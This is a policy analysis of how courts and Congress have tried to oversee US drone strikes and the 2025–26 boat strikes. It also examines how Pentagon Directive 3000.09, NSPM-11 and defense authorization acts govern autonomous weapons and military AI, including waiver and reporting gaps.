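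A drone strike on September 30, 2011, killed two Americans, Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan. Two weeks later a second strike killed al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, also an American. Their relatives sued senior officials personally for damages in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta*. This time the court rejected the government's argument that judges could not hear the case at all. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in 2014 that the family had stated a plausible claim that the government had killed Anwar without due process. But she dismissed the case because no statute let the family sue the officials for damages, and she declined to create a remedy that would draw judges into military and intelligence planning. She found no constitutional violation in the other two deaths because officials had not targeted Khan or Abdulrahman. The relatives did not appeal.

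The two rulings left a gap that Congress could have filled. Collyer's reasoning on Anwar al-Aulaqi depended on the lack of a legal remedy, and Congress could have created one by statute, at least for American citizens.

*Jaber v. United States* concerned two Yemenis, Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. A strike killed them in the Yemeni village of Khashamir in August 2012. Their family asked only for a declaration that the killings were unlawful. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington refused, relying on its earlier decision about a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges reasoned that ruling for the family would require them to second-guess the executive's decision that the strike was justified, which was a political question.

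Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion and a separate one. In the second, she agreed that precedent required the result but doubted that anyone else was overseeing the strikes. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check this power if judges would not. She wrote that Congress and the executive had to set a clear policy on drone strikes and precise ways of holding people to account. She did not examine the committees' closed work in any detail, so her remark is better evidence of how oversight looked to a judge than of what it achieved.

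One plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, briefly got further. He said he had narrowly survived several strikes and must be on a list of targets. Collyer let his due-process claim proceed in 2018, but dismissed it the next year after the government invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets. An appeals court then held that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him.

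Lawsuits seeking documents were more successful. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of a Justice Department opinion justifying the strike on Anwar al-Aulaqi, because officials had already discussed its reasoning in public. As with the presidential strike rules, litigation revealed what the government believed it could do but did not restrict its actions.

### The drone court

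After the killing of al-Aulaqi, some senators wanted a judge to review the names of targets in advance. Their model was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret panel of federal judges that has approved wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists since 1978. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, raised the idea in February 2013 at the confirmation hearing of John Brennan, Obama's nominee to run the CIA, and Feinstein said she would look at proposals. Under the narrowest version, the government would have to show a judge in secret that an American citizen abroad was an enemy combatant and a serious threat.

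The plan to have judges approve targeted killings drew several objections. The Constitution limits federal judges to deciding actual cases, and a secret request to kill someone has no opposing party. Judges have long issued search warrants, which wiretap orders resemble, but nothing in their usual work resembles a death warrant for someone who has never been charged. James Robertson, a former member of the surveillance court, argued publicly against giving judges the job. A judge could review a file on a man's role in al-Qaeda, but could not easily decide from a courtroom whether capture was feasible that day or whether children were nearby. Civil liberties groups feared that a court hearing only the government's side would approve nearly everything and make the strikes look more lawful than they were.

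Obama said in May 2013 that a court to review drone strikes would involve a third branch of government but raise serious constitutional issues. He was also wary of an independent board within the executive branch, which he thought might add bureaucracy without increasing public confidence. The law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed instead that families be able to sue for damages after a strike, so that a court could hear from both sides without time pressure. Congress enacted none of these plans. The executive branch opposed involving judges, and many of the strikes' strongest critics objected to the form of judicial review proposed.

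### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard, whom the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. The campaign that followed tests the same controls without the 2001 authorization, since nobody claims that Latin American drug gangs were involved in the September 11 attacks. Instead, the administration maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with 24 groups on a secret list. It has also kept secret the Justice Department opinion behind that position, and the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* describes a lawsuit to obtain it.

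The targeting standard is looser than the old presidential ones. *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh for the advocacy group WOLA, cites a Washington Post account of the military's order. The order requires "reasonable certainty" that adult males aboard are members of a listed group or affiliated with one, but does not require identifying anyone.

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, was the main statute limiting the Trump administration's strikes on boats in the Caribbean. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval must notify Congress within 48 hours, and must stop after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation or the president invokes a 30-day extension. Trump sent his notice on September 4, so the 60 days ended on November 3, but the strikes continued. An official told the Washington Examiner,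 in *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, that the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm’s way". The administration argued that there were no hostilities because most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hurt anyone.

During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, Obama's lawyers argued that the War Powers Resolution did not apply because there was no sustained fighting with hostile forces and there were no American ground troops, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits* (2025). Trump's version goes further in practice. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, pointed out that it would exempt any attack with a drone or other long-range weapon on people who cannot shoot back. He rejects the argument in Just Security's *Dissecting the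 Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the administration's other claim, because the strikes have to be part of an armed conflict to justify the killing and yet fall short of hostilities to avoid the resolution's deadline. If this reading stands, the resolution will do least to prevent undeclared wars fought with drones and other long-range weapons, which make such wars easiest to fight.

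Congress had several chances to object. On October 8, 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 48 votes to 51, according to Bloomberg Government's *Venezuela Boat Strikes Resolution Blocked by Republican Senators* (2025). Two Republicans voted for it and one Democrat voted against it. On December 17, the House rejected its own version by 210 to 216 and a measure against attacking Venezuela by 211 to 213, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, five Republican senators helped advance a war powers resolution on Venezuela by 52 to 47, though it would have needed Trump's signature. Trump pressed the five by telephone and in public, two of them changed sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to dismiss the resolution, according to AP's *Senate Republicans defeat Venezuela war powers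 resolution*.

Fighting can continue after Congress passes a war powers resolution. Both chambers adopted one on the war with Iran in June 2026, the Senate by 50 to 48. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and American forces kept exchanging fire with Iran for months.

Congress used its control of money to demand information about the boat strikes. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it threatened to withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of the strikes and the orders authorizing them, according to Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* (2025). Members of both parties supported the demand, but it put no condition on further strikes.

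By November 30, 2026, the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The strike that day was the first the military had announced in about five weeks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had promised in September to seek regional allies' approval, while reserving the right to act alone. Four senior House Democrats introduced another war powers resolution that month.

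Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that two lawsuits are also under way. Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 sued for wrongful death in Massachusetts, and Ecuadorian fishermen who survived an attack sued in Pittsburgh. The fishermen's case is unusually awkward for the government because Ecuador's navy had reportedly inspected their boat hours before the attack and found no contraband. *Jaber* does not bind courts in either place, but the government will probably rely on its reasoning.

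### What closed oversight achieved

Feinstein defended the committees by arguing that they could see what the public could not and used that access to press the CIA on each strike. Secrecy helps this kind of oversight. Staff can ask about sources and watch video that no agency would show at an open hearing, and an agency that expects questions every month has a reason to be careful. Such influence would leave little public trace, so the lack of evidence in the record does not prove that the committees had none.

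Some of the committees' conclusions can be checked, however. Feinstein said that strikes had typically killed civilians in single digits each year. She based this on executive figures that the committee had done its best to verify. For 2009, 2010 and 2011, even New America's lowest estimates for Pakistan alone are in double digits. The government's later total for 2009 to 2015 averages 9 to 17 a year, although it includes military strikes. Either outside groups were badly wrong three years in a row, or the committee was relying on an undercount.

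The committees also lacked basic documents. Members had long sought the Justice Department's opinions on killing American citizens, but Obama let the intelligence committees see them only in February 2013, on the eve of Brennan's hearing and more than a year after al-Aulaqi's death. He gave them access because he needed the Senate's votes to confirm Brennan. A month later Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up the nomination by speaking for almost 13 hours. He obtained a letter from the attorney general conceding that the president could not use a drone to kill an American on American soil who was not engaged in combat.

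Congress could also use its budget power when it wanted to. In early 2014 the Washington Post reported that lawmakers had used a secret part of a spending bill to obstruct Obama's plan to move drone strikes from the CIA to the Pentagon. Their move undercuts the charge that Congress could only listen. It also suggests that members who knew the program well mostly approved of it, and that some of what looks like weak oversight was probably agreement.

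The boat strikes are harder to explain that way, because even the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, had to write to Hegseth to ask for the orders and the legal rationale. The Pentagon said it then provided several of the documents, but Congress was still demanding the orders in December. Members who get access may be unable to use what they learn in public. At a hearing in June 2026, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, disclosed that evidence of drugs on board was not one of the military's three criteria for striking a boat, but he was not allowed to say what the criteria were.

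## Executive-branch rules on military AI

The presidential drone rules governed whom the United States could kill and how sure officials had to be before a strike. No president has published a comparable rule on which weapons may choose their own targets. That question falls mainly under the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each issued broader orders on AI in national security, and in his, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

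### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories and sends some of them to a special review by senior officials, who can approve them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack. Lawfare described the belief in a ban as widespread even inside the Defense Department, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says a number of news reports have spread it.

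A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets and autonomous if the weapon selects them itself. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as such a group, but a general class of targets or a model of tank does not, so the operator cannot select every enemy tank in a region at once.

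Every weapon under the directive must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment here covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control, and a commander could make all of these decisions before launch. In addition to this design standard, the people who use the weapon have a separate, more general duty to take "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

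The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. Developers must test it against realistic enemy countermeasures. But the directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, without giving a figure for what is acceptable.

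An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check the design and test plans, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the department makes the weapon available for real operations, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in a second review. The officials then examine test results, operator training and the final legal review. They must also verify that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. All four officials answer to the secretary of defense.

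Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. These defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits this exemption. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed platforms.

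The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need applies only to the senior review, and Congress must now be notified of it. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the human-judgment standard and comply with the law of war. But the waiver removes the main step at which officials outside the weapon's program check whether it meets that standard.

### A loitering munition under the directive

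A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the Army wants one whose software can recognize armored vehicles. A commander marks an area on a map and sets a time limit, and the munition attacks the armored vehicles it finds there. An operator watches the video and can call off any dive.

This munition is autonomous even if someone is watching it, because it needs no further human input to attack. "Armored vehicles in this area" describes a class of targets, so the commander has not selected a specific target group. The exemptions for defensive weapons do not apply either, since the munition searches for vehicles to attack. The Army would therefore need both approvals.

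If the Army removed the operator's link because it expected the enemy to jam radio signals, the munition would still need the same approvals from the same officials, and the directive wouldn't forbid it. But it should be harder to approve, because people could exercise judgment only before launch. The reviewers would have to believe that the limits on area and time, together with the recognition software, were enough to keep the munition from hitting, for example, an armored ambulance.

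If the Army already had approval for the supervised version of the weapon, removing the operator would not automatically require a new approval. The directive requires another review when changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures are large enough to take a weapon outside its earlier approval. Removing the operator is not specifically listed among those changes. The department decides whether a change is large enough, and officials would probably decide that this one is, because the software would have to work without correction in a jammed environment.

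The Army could avoid the senior review by requiring the operator to approve each target vehicle before the munition dives. The munition would then count as semi-autonomous, even with identical hardware, as long as the Army did not also intend it to have an autonomous mode. Tan cites the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Since the category depends on intended use, an unused ability to select targets does not by itself trigger the review. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify such a weapon as an autonomous one without approval, but this rule is a weaker safeguard than building the weapon without that ability.

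An operator's choice of target can also go out of date. In another of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The 2023 definition does rule out treating "any armored vehicle" as a target group, though Tan considers this unclear. The scattered formation is a harder case because the operator did choose those tanks, but only the software can now judge which ones they were.

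### From 2012 to 2023

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already contained the human-judgment standard and the double approval. The 2023 revision changed many of the details.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | Not defined | Defined, excluding general classes and types |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending manned bases and platforms | Also those defending drones and uncrewed vessels |
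| What those exempt weapons may target | Anything except humans | Equipment only |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start selecting its own targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |
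| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the department's AI principles |

The revision tightened some limits, especially through its definition of a target group, and loosened others. The removal of two safeguards matters less than it may appear from the table. If the department intended a drone to choose new targets after losing contact, it would count as autonomous under the 2023 text and need senior review. A separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so a waiver only excuses the senior officials from checking that the review took place. Still, an engineer or lawyer in a hurry can apply an explicit rule more easily than one they have to piece together from several paragraphs.

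Neither the department nor its critics regarded the revision as a major change. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that he wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way. Human Rights Watch complained that the revision kept the waivers and the ambiguous terms. A later article in Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a flowchart and a working group to advise weapon developers had turned a vague review process into one they could complete. Developers are now less likely to skip the review by accident, but autonomous weapons are also easier to approve.

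The 2023 text requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, much of which was still unfinished in April 2026. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor it for changes that could make it fail. The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials working on military AI projects, and three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ. Four said their project requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The survey suggests that reviewers may lack some of the information they are supposed to check, but it does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

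### Memorandum 25 and its replacement

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. The military could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The prohibitions did not cover autonomous weapons, which remained under Directive 3000.09.

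These prohibitions were mostly more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they depended on the president who had approved them. Under Trump, the Pentagon began to change direction before he formally withdrew them. In a memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the goal of an "AI-first" military. He also told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took this to mean that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints. This is a reasonable inference because internal rules often forbid or delay things that the law allows. For example, the requirement that three senior Pentagon officials approve an autonomous weapon does not come from any general law of war.

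According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

Trump's NSPM-11 of June 5 then rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", wording broad enough to cover the list of prohibited uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said "ideological mandates" had slowed the adoption of AI. NSPM-11 prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance clause adds little because such surveillance is already forbidden. The public text has no rule on nuclear weapons or casualty estimates. Officials may have put such rules in the classified annex, or in a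 separate policy on AI in national security systems that was also due within 90 days, so their absence from the public text does not prove that the government has dropped them.

Outside readers disagreed about whether NSPM-11 made AI governance more or less cautious. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the administration becoming more careful and pointed to the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing. Much of the disagreement arises because EPIC compared the memorandum with Biden's, while Klare compared it with Trump's own hands-off policy of 2025. Neither comparison reveals much about autonomous weapons, because NSPM-11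 left the substance of that policy to the new directive.

### The overdue directive

Hegseth had until September 3, 2026, to issue the new directive. As of December 6, the 2023 text appeared to be the latest public version. NSPM-11 does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, but the department must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members could know of a revision that the public has not seen.

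The White House memorandum leaves the content of the update largely open. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that the systems respect "the chain of command". It must also fit a general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A weapon could arguably meet that definition if its operator learned of a mistaken attack and prevented the next one. The memorandum does not require human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep, strengthen or drop the 2023 standard and still claim to have complied.

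Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the new command to begin operating. The plan in the memo was to consult Congress about special powers for the command, but the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. The rule on what the command's weapons may do is already overdue.

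### Should the rules change often?

At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She said the department was combining autonomous munitions with AI-driven targeting at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected policies on autonomy to change more often than in the past.

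Michael mainly argued that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk. The military wants autonomous systems that can find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, he noted, while Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defense would include interceptors in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The interceptors support his argument well, because waiting for a person to approve each shot could make them useless, yet the exemption for "local defense" of bases and crewed platforms does not obviously cover a weapon in orbit. The mine example is weaker because a vehicle that only looks for mines is unarmed, so the directive does not apply to it.

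Horowitz told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 version of the directive to adapt to new technologies. Its human-judgment standard is flexible enough to cover an interceptor, and the directive already lets the under secretary for policy issue guidance on how to apply it. New weapons may well justify occasional changes to the list of exemptions, but they are a poor reason to rewrite the basic standard every year.

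Others want the update to cover targeting software as well as weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Frequent revision could therefore tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

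Critics of frequent revision worry about who would control it. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) objected that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without congressional approval. Another, Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told the journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". In his June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Some senior officers are cautious too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit, but said that humans must be confident it will direct violence "only where we intend it" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI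 while protecting Americans*, 2026).

Michael's role illustrates the critics' point. He is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and the office that promotes responsible AI now reports to him, according to Military Times. Even if he is right about what the military needs, the same official helps develop the weapons, votes on whether they proceed and argues for changing the rules, and no one outside the department has to agree.

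### The Trump–Xi understanding

An unwritten executive pledge can be even weaker. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", without details. China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

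These phrases could require quite different things. A commander who marks out an area and launches the unsupervised loitering munition is "involved" in a military decision. The munition is much less clearly "always under human control" after its radio link fails. Read strictly, China's wording would rule out a weapon that the Pentagon can approve under Directive 3000.09. Without an agreed text, each government can choose the reading that suits the weapons it wants to build.

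Governments can put such promises in writing without making them legally binding. In November 2023, the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a state departs from the declaration, other governments can at least cite its text. Bessent's account gives American officers no instructions, and a Pentagon lawyer reviewing a new weapon would still turn to the directive. Hegseth could change that by writing the understanding into the overdue update.

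## Laws that require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons

In three consecutive defense authorization acts, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on how it changes, applies and waives Directive 3000.09, but it has not yet written the directive's human-judgment standard into law. Two of those acts also contain broader provisions on military AI, including a statement about nuclear weapons and two new bodies inside the Pentagon.

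### The three reporting duties

The first duty became law in December 2023, eleven months after the Pentagon revised the directive. Lawmakers wanted to hear about the next revision, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). The secretary of defense must brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers within 30 days after modifying the directive, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, 2023). The briefing must describe the change and explain the reasons for it, but Section 251 does not require anything in writing.

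A year later, Congress asked about individual weapons. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary must send the same committees a yearly report with four lists of lethal autonomous weapons: those that senior officials approved, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that failed to win approval. The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and the requirement ends on December 31, 2029. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* linked the provision to the Pentagon's continued silence about specific weapons. The last list may be the most informative, because if it is always empty, that could mean either that the reviews are not rigorous or that developers drop weak proposals before anyone votes on them.

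Section 1061 of the FY2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. Unlike the yearly report, this requirement has no end date. It is now section 130g of title 10, although another section has the same number, according to a footnote in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*.

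Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the yearly report. The directive's 2023 text no longer expressly rules out waiving a legal review, and if the deputy secretary ever waived one, the weapon would now have to appear on the list.

### The nuclear provision

Section 1638 of the FY2025 act declares a US policy on AI and nuclear weapons, but it has little binding force. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section does not prohibit any system, withhold any money or require any report. Officials who automated one step of a launch could argue that the remaining human steps were enough.

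The advocacy group Encode helped develop the provision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes it as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control, but the words "should not" don't support a reading that strong. Still, the statement is harder to remove than the nuclear rule in Biden's Memorandum 25 was, because it remains in statute until Congress repeals it.

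### A waiver from signature to committee

Suppose the Army wants to use the unsupervised loitering munition described earlier, which hunts for armored vehicles in a marked area, before the senior review is complete. One of the officials who would normally review the weapon asks for a waiver, and on March 2, 2027, the deputy secretary signs one that he expects to last 12 months. This example assumes that the waiver clause survives the rewrite of the directive. The munition must still pass testing and a legal review, but the Army does not have to wait for Congress before using it.

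The Pentagon has until April 1 to notify the defense committees. If the military uses the munition outside a declared war zone in the first week of March, members could learn about the strike from the separate 48-hour notice about sensitive operations before they learn that the weapon had not gone through its review.

The notice could say only that the Army urgently needs a weapon that works when the enemy jams radio signals, that the weapon is a loitering munition able to select armored vehicles, and that the waiver should last a year. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex, which would probably contain the location and the munition's technical performance. Section 1061 does not require test results, the size of the area the munition may search, or the precautions for civilians, so even the annex could omit them. It also does not require anyone to publish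 the unclassified part.

The munition would next appear in the yearly report due on December 31, 2027, with the date of its waiver.

A member of Congress who is worried about autonomous weapons can write to the secretary, but the secretary does not have to answer. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June 2026, a week after Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive. He gave Hegseth two weeks to answer six questions, including whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to civilian harm. The committees could also ask for a classified briefing or question the deputy secretary at a hearing, where members have more leverage because they write the department's budget.

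None of these steps would suspend the waiver. Congress could stop the munition against the Pentagon's wishes only by cutting off its funding or passing some other statute, probably over a veto. If members waited for the next defense authorization act, the 12 months might be nearly over by the time it passed.

### What the duties miss

The committees learn of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has signed it, and a three-week waiver could expire before the notice was due. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to update the committees when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. If the deputy secretary signed a new waiver for the Army's munition in March 2028, that would presumably require a new notice. If he only extended the old one, the department could argue that it had not issued a new waiver. The munition might also be missing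 from the next yearly report, which covers only the period since the previous one. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring notice of every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

A more basic weakness is that all three duties depend on a directive that the Pentagon writes. Suppose the new version exempted every loitering munition that attacks only vehicles. The Army would no longer need a waiver for these munitions, so Congress would receive no waiver notice. The munitions would not appear on the yearly lists either, because senior officials would no longer review them. Congress would receive one briefing about the change, up to 30 days after it took effect, and might hear nothing more about these munitions.

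Recent diplomacy gives members of Congress a reason to want earlier notice. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting, describes talks in Geneva on international rules for weapons that use AI. At the session that ended on September 4, 2026, American and Russian diplomats got negotiators to remove requirements that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The American position makes a looser text for the new directive more plausible, though it does not determine what the directive will contain.

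The Pentagon could not easily avoid most of the reporting by renaming the directive. The waiver notices cover "any successor directive" and the yearly reports cover "any successor document". Section 251 has no such phrase, so the Pentagon could argue that canceling Directive 3000.09 and issuing a differently numbered one was not a "modification". Congress could have prevented this by adding "any successor directive" to Section 251, though the argument would be weak because replacing a rule changes it.

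Other decisions fall outside the reports altogether. The yearly lists need not include weapons exempt from senior review, such as semi-autonomous weapons and the Phalanx gun. Section 1066 does not define "lethal", so the department could leave out some weapons designed to hit only equipment. Section 251 does not cover the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, although the doctrine may affect more strikes than the directive does. NDTV reported that a Joint Staff spokesperson called those revisions "significant".

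### The two new bodies

The FY2026 act also ordered the Pentagon to create two groups with wider responsibilities. Section 1533 sets up a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models the military uses. Section 1535 sets up the AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Basumallik and colleagues list the deadlines.

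| Date | Assessment team (section 1533) | Steering committee (section 1535) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | | Pentagon establishes the committee |
| June 1, 2026 | Pentagon establishes the team | |
| January 1, 2027 | Pentagon names leads for specialized areas | |
| January 31, 2027 | | Committee reports to Congress |
| June 1, 2027 | Team completes the assessment framework | |
| December 31, 2027 | | Committee ends |
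| January 1, 2028 | Pentagon completes assessments of major AI systems | |
| December 31, 2030 | Team ends | |

The assessment framework has to cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles, but Congress let the Pentagon decide what level of performance to require. The duty to assess "major" AI systems applies only to those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and it excludes systems that exist only for research, development or testing. The number of users is a reasonable way to find software that matters to the department's daily work, but a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. For example, a targeting model used by 200 intelligence analysts could escape the mandatory assessment even if its recommendations contributed to hundreds of strikes.

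The schedule is also slow. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon could adopt and replace several before the first assessments are due. NSPM-11 gave the department 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to revise its purchasing procedures so it could quickly adopt the most advanced models. The team's guidelines for evaluating future models may come after those procedures are in use.

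The steering committee has to produce a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and a strategy that includes guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". It also has to assess what adversaries are doing. It only has to meet once every three months, and Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle disagreements between parts of the department. The committee will exist for 11 months after its report is due, but the law sets no specific task for that period.

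Other parts of the act cover how the military buys and tests AI. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI systems, which the department must apply to contractors while weighing the drawbacks of slowing development. Hegseth had already stated in his January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can test AI without affecting real operations.

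### What is known about compliance

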